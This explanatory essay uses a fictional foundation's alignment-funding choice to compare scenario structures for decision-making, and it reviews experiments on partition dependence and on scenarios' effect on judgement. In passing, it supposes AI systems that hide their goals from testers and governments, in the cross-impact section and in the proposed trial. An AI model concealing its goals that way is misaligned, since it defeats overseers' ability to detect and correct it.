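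The two original drivers also affect the outcome by different amounts. Under the split, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 41.5 points higher if alignment is easier, but only 24.5 points higher if political will is high. Ranking the drivers by these effects would put alignment difficulty far ahead, although learning about either is equally useful for the decision, worth 5.25 points.

The same distinction appears in government appraisal. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an imaginary project called Willow has a net benefit of £582,000. If its equipment costs 40% more than expected, the benefit falls sharply to £432,000, but the project is still worth doing.

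A count of how often a driver changes the choice can also mislead, because some changes are worth very little. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, multiply the chance that the best choice changes by the average payoff the decision-maker would otherwise lose. They applied this to a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment gave 108 weeks of quality-adjusted survival. The original analysts had judged the choice to be sensitive to five factors, but learning any one of them was worth less than 1.3 weeks. The most valuable factor to learn was one the original analysts had not flagged.

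The weapon would matter to the foundation if the foundation considered a fourth plan that reduces the danger, such as paying for vaccine research. It would also matter if the danger were evidence about political will, perhaps because it frightens governments. Suppose the danger has a 50% chance of existing, and political will has an 80% chance of being high if the danger exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Learning whether the danger exists would then be worth 2.25 points, the same as the imperfect study. So a factor that the foundation leaves out as a driver may still make a good signpost.

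### Changing the numbers and the weights

The split leads the campaign by only one point on average. Each configuration has a quarter of the weight, so a four-point change in one entry would remove that lead. The two plans would tie if the campaign's chance with harder alignment and high political will were 74 instead of 70. HM Treasury calls 74 in this case a switching value, the value at which a variable would change the conclusion. Research's entry in the same row would have to rise from 30 to 44 to match the split's average.

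Nobody can estimate these chances to within four percentage points, so the foundation shouldn't be confident that the split is better than the campaign. It has better grounds for choosing the split over research.

The weights matter too. If political will remains equally likely to be high or low, the best plan depends on the chance that alignment is harder:

| Chance that alignment is harder | Plan with the highest average |
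|---|---|
| Below 28% | Research |
| 28% to 57% | Split |
| Above 57% | Campaign |

The thresholds for political will are almost the same. With difficulty at 50–50, research is best if the chance of high political will is below 29%, and the campaign is best above 58%. An alignment optimist who puts the chance of harder alignment at 30% and a pessimist who puts it at 55% can therefore agree on the split.

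The split's lead also depends on the assumption that the first $10 million spent on either research or the campaign does more good than the second. This puts the split's score slightly above the midpoint of the research and campaign scores in every row. Without that assumption, the split would score 70, 82.5, 17.5 and 50, and its average would fall to 55. The campaign would then have the best average, and the split and the campaign would tie on largest regret at 20.

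How much the first $10 million achieves depends partly on what other funders are doing. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that far more money goes to making the transition safe than to stopping the race, so even someone with more hope for the safety work may think an extra grant would do more good if it went to stopping the race. If existing grants had already paid for the best research projects, and this lowered the split's score by two points in every row, the campaign would lead by 56.25 to 55.25. The foundation should therefore estimate what its own money would add to each field rather than how promising the field is as a whole.

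### The case as an outcome list

The simplest outcome list has two futures, one in which the world avoids catastrophe and one in which it doesn't. Every plan scores 100 in the first future and 0 in the second, so the list can't rank the plans. If the foundation also values its money, keeping the $20 million absurdly looks better than all three plans, because the foundation is richer in both futures.

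*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same mistake as a classroom exercise in philosophy. A student deciding whether to study for an exam draws a table with one column for passing and one for failing. Not studying is more fun in either column, so the student concludes that studying is a waste of effort. The table doesn't show that studying makes passing more likely.

One repair is to let the probabilities depend on the choice. The student has a 90% chance of passing with study and 20% without. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. The expected values are

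study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

so the student should study. The foundation could likewise write a 57.25% chance of avoiding catastrophe beside the split. This ranks the plans correctly, but the list doesn't show where the 57.25 came from. If governments rejected a treaty the next day, the foundation couldn't use the list to work out whether to change its plan.

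The other repair is to replace the outcomes with drivers. Joyce requires that decision-makers do not believe they can influence which of the listed states occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a method by Brian Skyrms that separates what people can influence from what they can't. For the foundation, it amounts to

value of a plan = the sum, over all configurations, of the configuration's probability × the plan's chance of avoiding catastrophe in it

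The foundation measures political will before the campaign begins, because the campaign is meant to increase it. If the foundation instead raised the chance of high political will to 60% for the campaign alone, the campaign's average would rise to 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.6 × 75 = 60, above the split's. But this would count the campaign's effect on governments twice, because the original scores of 80 and 70 already include it.

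Published scenarios can include a plan's success in less obvious ways. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, assessed more than forty European policies and kept twenty that did well in all five of its scenarios. In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI incident or evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps pauses. For the foundation, this scenario already includes much of what the campaign is trying to achieve.

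The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the same limitation because it presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is the kind of result the campaign wants.

### A two-axis grid and a morphological field

Difficulty and political will fit on a two-axis grid, which makes their interaction easy to see. Research is the best single plan in three corners and the campaign is best in the fourth, so political will changes which of the two is better only if alignment is harder. The foundation could explain this to its board in five minutes.

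A grid with stories but no payoffs would hide the split's advantage. It might also draw the board's attention to the worst corner, where the choice matters little. And because each axis has only two values, the board wouldn't see that the foundation should change its plan when the chance of harder alignment passes 28% or 57%.

Ranking drivers by impact, the usual way of choosing axes, could also remove the wrong driver. Suppose the terrorist weapon halved every chance in the payoff table instead of subtracting 15 points. The split's average would fall by 28.6 points, more than the 24.5 points that separate high from low political will. The weapon would replace political will on the grid, even though halving every chance doesn't change which plan is best.

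A morphological field can include all three drivers. With two values each, they give eight configurations and twelve pairs of values to check, and no pair is impossible. The field contains each of the original four configurations twice, once with the weapon and once without. The foundation has to fill in the payoffs to learn that the extra four are irrelevant to the choice.

Its requirement that the values cover every possibility is more useful, because someone then has to define "harder". The word could mean that alignment needs another ten years of research, or that nobody will ever solve it. If political will is high, the campaign may be the best plan in both cases, but the foundation would need to seek different laws. A temporary slowdown would give researchers enough time in the first case, while only a permanent ban would help in the second.

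### A cross-impact table

So far the foundation has treated the two drivers as unrelated. To fill in a cross-impact table, it has to score how much each driver affects the other. Political will can't change how hard alignment is, so that effect scores zero. But the difficulty of alignment could raise or lower political will.

If alignment is harder, AI systems may cause more visible accidents, and frightened voters may demand action. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a discussion on LessWrong, expects with low confidence that alarming events will become roughly serious enough to push governments into an agreement. But the hardest problems may instead involve systems that hide their goals, in which case AI would seem safe and governments would see no reason to act.

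Even the smallest non-zero score leaves only two self-consistent combinations, and the direction of influence determines which two:

| Effect of harder alignment on political will | Combinations that hold | Research | Campaign | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Easier with low will; harder with high will | 55 | 65 | 63.5 |
| None | All four | 53.75 | 56.25 | 57.25 |
| Lowers it | Easier with high will; harder with low will | 52.5 | 47.5 | 51 |

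The best plan changes from the campaign to the split, and then to research. This question did not come up under the other structures, and it may be the most important one the foundation could investigate.

The table also overstates the answer, because it removes combinations that are only less likely. Suppose instead that the foundation keeps all four combinations, leaves each driver at 50–50 overall, and varies only the chance that political will is high if alignment is harder. The split is best when that chance is between 15% and 70%. The foundation therefore needs fairly strong evidence of a link between the drivers before abandoning the split, though less to justify the campaign than to justify research.

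### A failure region

To find a failure region, the foundation has to decide what counts as failure, such as a less than 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe or a regret of more than 10 points.

| Definition of failure | Where research fails | Where the campaign fails | Where the split fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance below 50% | Harder alignment | Harder alignment, low will | Harder alignment, low will |
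| Regret above 10 points | Harder alignment, high will | Easier alignment, low will | Harder alignment, high will |

Under the first definition, the campaign and the split have the same failure region, so it gives no reason to choose between them. It does show that all three plans are inadequate when alignment is harder and political will is low, which is a reason to look for a fourth.

The second definition is better for choosing among the existing plans. The split's failure region is where the foundation would most regret not spending its whole budget on the campaign. If it learned that alignment was harder and governments were willing to act, it should move the research half of the budget to the campaign.

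If the foundation required a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the split would fail whenever alignment was harder, because it scores only 55 there. There are only four configurations, so the foundation can read all this from the payoff table without a search program.

### How the structures compare

The entries for effort and communication are rough judgements, since both depend on the people involved.

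| Structure | Effort | Number of drivers | Treatment of causes | Ease of communication | Visibility of the point where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome list | Hours | None needed | Leaves them out or mixes them with results | Very easy | None if the list already contains the plan's success |
| Two-axis grid | Days | Two | Explains them in stories | Easy | Good for those two drivers once someone adds payoffs |
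| Morphological field | Days to weeks | Often four to ten | Records which values can occur together | Hard until someone picks a few scenarios | Poor until someone finds the best plan in each configuration |
| Cross-impact table | Weeks | About three to fifteen | Records the direction and strength of influence | Moderate, because the scores need explaining | Indirect: it shows which combinations last, and payoffs show which plan suits them |
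| Failure region | Weeks to months, usually with a computer model | Nine or more is practical | Depends on the model's assumptions | The region is easy to explain, the search is not | High, if the definition of failure compares the plans |

The grid, the field and the cross-impact table all need payoffs before they can show where the choice changes, and the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of drivers and values. The foundation needed 12 estimates for three plans in four configurations. With ten drivers of four values each, it would need more than three million, so it would have to calculate payoffs with a model or estimate them for only a few configurations.

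## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

The foundation's payoff table needed a probability for each driver, which people would have to estimate. Experiments show that people give different probabilities depending on how a list divides the future. There is much less evidence on whether any kind of scenario set helps them make better decisions.

### Splitting a category raises its probability

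*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies of partition dependence, in which people lean towards an even split when they divide probability among the categories on a list. With five categories, they seem to start at 20% each, then adjust too little for what they know. A possibility split across four of the five categories therefore gets a higher total than the same possibility listed as one.

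Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) give figures from two of these studies in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision analysis, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. All of them saw five ranges, but half saw "more than 1,000" as a single range and the other half saw it split into four. In the other study, MBA students with some training in probability judged where two stock indices would end the year. They knew the Nasdaq fairly well and the Jakarta index hardly at all.

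| Event | Median probability as one category | Median probability when split | Implied weight on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (one of five) | 27% (four of five) | 25% |
| Nasdaq closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 50% (three of four) | 50% |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 75% (three of four) | 100% |

The last column comes from a simple model, similar to one in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*:

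stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × even share

The even share is the fraction of the lines that the event takes up. For the society, it rose by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, while the median answer rose by 15 points, so the weight is w = 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. These weights are rough because they compare the medians of different groups, but they fit Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge reduces the bias without removing it, even among leading experts.

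Naming the possibilities within an outcome doesn't seem to make people judge it more likely. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would next top a magazine's ranking. Listing the alternatives as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" did not raise the probability people gave, but asking them to judge each school separately raised the total. A writer can therefore probably describe a catastrophe in detail without inflating its probability much, as long as it remains a single item in the list of scenarios.

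### Five bad futures and one good one

Someone with no relevant knowledge who sees a list of five bad futures and one good one will tend to put the chance of a bad future at 5/6, or 83%. If the list has one of each, the same person will say 50%.

This could change the foundation's choice. Suppose its advisers believe there is a 40% chance that alignment is harder, but give half the weight to treating every line on the list as equally likely, as the students did for the Nasdaq. If the list has one line for "easier" and one for "harder", they will say 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 45%. If it has one line for "easier" and five for different ways alignment could be harder, they will say 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 83 = 62%. In the earlier example, the equal split was the best plan up to 57% and the campaign was best above that, so the foundation would switch to the campaign only because the list had more lines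 for "harder". With the experts' weight of 25%, the answers would be 42.5% and 51%, and the foundation would keep the equal split with either list.

Neither building the set from drivers nor making its items mutually exclusive prevents this bias. Automated AI research appears in 80% of the combinations the Centre for Future Generations kept after its exclusions, so people who rated those combinations one by one would probably shift their estimate of its likelihood towards 80%. Asking about each driver separately is safer. The foundation could also give half its advisers a short list and the other half a long one, and use the gap between their answers to measure the bias.

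The way a list divides its options also affects how people split a budget. In a study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, executive MBA students allocated a fictional company's capital. The American health care business received a median of 33% when it was one of three divisions, but 20% when the same company was split into six units. A foundation that sets aside money for each risk on its list could make the same mistake, although the students were not spending real money.

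Ding and Feldman's large replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, suggests some caution. It repeated four earlier experiments with 603 Americans, and three of the four mostly held up. These experiments changed only the wording of a question, which is a weaker influence than a printed list. For example, people gave a median probability of 24% when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, and 15% when asked whether the hottest day would be Sunday. The means differed by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.55 in the original work.

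The fourth experiment asked people to choose between $10 for certain and $50 if a named company's shares rose the most that day. In the original study, 23% took the gamble with one wording and 11% with the other. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that lists distort people's probability estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that they distort choices.

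### Confidence before and after scenarios

The experiments discussed so far all concern how to divide a list. Research on confidence mostly tests whether using scenarios affects it at all, and the results conflict. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for earlier experiments and found only three, all with students. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate.

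Unlike Schoemaker, Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, so some of the widening Schoemaker found might have happened without scenarios. The MBA students also knew more about their subject, and either difference could explain why the results conflict. In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded. The students also rated their own decisions more highly, which is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

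In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock described how experts thought through many ways a country's future might go, then gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than one. Each future had become easier to believe, and the experts did not lower the probabilities of the others enough.

Scaling the numbers down to total 100% does not fix them. Suppose an expert gives five bad futures 18% each and one good future 50%, for a total of 140%. After scaling, the bad futures together have 64% and the good one has 36%, although the same expert might have said 50–50 if asked only about good and bad. A planner can avoid impossible totals by asking for the chance that alignment is harder, then for the chance of high political will if it is and if it isn't, and multiplying. The four resulting probabilities always add up to 100%, though the expert may still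 lean towards an even split in each answer.

### Whether scenarios change decisions

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making real plans in workshops at a state transport department, a port and a federal agency in the United States. The three organisations were considering investments such as roads and rail lines for the next 30 years. The experts included company executives and government planners. Each gave an opinion of the investments, studied one scenario in a group, gave an opinion again, and then heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

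At the port, 70% of the 285 judgements had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence barely rose, from 81.1% to 81.4%. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

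There was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The 351 pairs of answers at the federal agency came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it would be with 351 independent pairs. The experts also would not have to answer for the consequences.

The results for single scenarios are more useful to someone judging a published AI story. Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random within each profession. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53%. These comparisons are slightly circular, because the experts' own votes helped decide what counted as useful. Still, a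 foundation whose staff have read only *AI 2027* should expect them to favour plans that suit that scenario. Experts who began fully certain changed their minds about half as often as the average.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to choose a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that showed some of them the uncertainty as scenarios and others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those shown scenarios chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

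That is an advantage if the planner wants a robust plan. Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, refers to finding the successful adaptive strategy as the "right" decision. An alignment planner may have no such answer to check against, and focusing on the worst case can mislead. In the foundation's example, its choice mattered little in the most frightening configuration.

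Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, people chose worse production levels when they saw best-case and worst-case scenarios in addition to past demand figures. They focused on whichever scenario agreed with the latest figure and discounted the other. Scenarios that explained why demand could rise or fall might have given them a better basis for choosing, but the experiment did not test that.

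Parker and colleagues come closest to comparing structures. They interviewed experts about scenarios written in the usual way and scenarios produced from simulations through scenario discovery. The experts found the written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the simulation-based scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for weighing and choosing between options. This supports using both kinds at different stages, but the evidence is experts' opinions about what would help, which may differ from what does.

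Parker and colleagues also ran two experiments on how to describe the futures in which a plan fails. Users liked the simplicity and accuracy of descriptions that combined several drivers into one, but mainly when the drivers were alike. The testing company's sum of its lead and the legally required testing time should therefore work well, since both are measured in months, but a sum of political will and chip prices probably wouldn't.

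### The expert panel's three speeds of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and AI company staff, about AI scenarios. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios for 2030. In slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In moderate progress, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take a person up to five days. In rapid progress, it outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

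The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so a planner can treat them as three values of one driver. Respondents consider which scenario matches best, so every future counts under exactly one of the three. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that the lack of a stagnation scenario may pull answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower futures and that more scenarios would tire respondents. The reply doesn't address whether the missing scenario affects people's answers.

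Partition dependence alone would probably not change the averages much. If the panel gave an even split the same 25% weight as the decision analysts did, removing that influence would change the averages from 28, 49 and 23 to about 26, 54 and 20. Measuring the actual effect would require a survey that divides the scenarios differently. The author said the institute was running tests of question framing. The post reports that in an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as lightning strikes. The author attributed the difference to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities.

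Each scenario also combines several abilities that could improve at different rates. In the slow-progress scenario, AI rarely solves difficult research problems, and household robots can load a dishwasher only slowly and with some help. If AI got much better at research while robots stayed clumsy, someone who cares mainly about research would choose a faster scenario than someone who cares about robots. An alignment planner would do better with a driver that covers only the speed of AI research.

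The post's other objection is that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that 5% would. The average share is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5 = 30.5%, close to the expert's 30% probability, but an expert who reported the most likely share would say 5%. The author defended the format because it lets the institute reward accurate answers. In December 2025 the institute changed the report's wording to describe shares of the panel.

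The panel's later questions use the scenarios better. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, first if AI progress is slow and then if it is rapid.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
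| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This keeps the driver separate from the outcome. It doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same amount, because rapid progress may come with other dangers, such as intense rivalry. It also doesn't show which plan to choose. For that, the institute would have to ask for the chance of catastrophe under each plan at each speed. The foundation could commission those six estimates for its three plans at two speeds.

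### A trial that would compare structures

No published trial appears to have given people the same decision and the same facts in different scenario structures and measured how well they chose. Participants in the existing experiments were mostly students, managers or members of the public, and none of the experiments on decisions concerned alignment strategy. AI researchers mostly use scenarios for other purposes. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers, 21 of them mainly about AI, and identified five main uses of scenarios. These include learning what people need and anticipating risks, but not testing whether scenarios improve decisions.

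Real scenario projects are hard to compare because organisers usually customise them, using different methods over different periods, as the scenario scholar Thomas Chermack notes in a remark quoted by Crawford. A trial could avoid this problem by using a fictional case like the foundation's $20 million. All participants would read the same facts about alignment difficulty, political will and the three plans, and would be randomly split into four equal groups. One group would also receive an outcome list, another a two-axis grid, and a third a description of where each plan fails. The fourth would receive no scenarios, but extra reading of the same length.

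Participants would choose a plan and then receive news, such as governments rejecting a treaty or an AI system hiding its goals from its testers. Only some of the news should change their choice, and the main measure would be how often they correctly switched or stayed. This would directly test the claim that drivers help planners see which facts matter. Each group would also give probabilities, with half its members using categories that split the bad futures, to measure partition dependence under each structure.

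The trial would favour the grid if its two drivers always determined the right answer, so some cases should contain a danger whose cause is missing from the grid. An outcome list might do better on those cases, because an outcome such as "people lose control of AI systems" covers causes that nobody listed. The researchers should also decide the right answers before the trial, and use only cases where optimists and pessimists about alignment agree on the answer.

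If 50% of people respond correctly with an outcome list, the researchers would need about 170 people for each structure, or 680 in all, to detect a rise to 65%. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing only the outcome list and the grid would take 340 people, almost exactly the size of the institute's panel. The researchers could therefore run the full trial with managers and policy staff and repeat that one comparison with AI experts.

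Boards also decide in groups, and *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, 2022) considers whether experiments should study individuals or something larger. If the trial used groups of five whose members' answers were only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), it would need 1.4 times as many people (1 + 4 × 0.1), or 476 for the two structures. That is more than the whole panel, so a trial with experts may have to begin with individuals. Phadnis and colleagues note that nobody knows how long the effect of a scenario exercise lasts, so the researchers should test everyone again some months later with fresh news.
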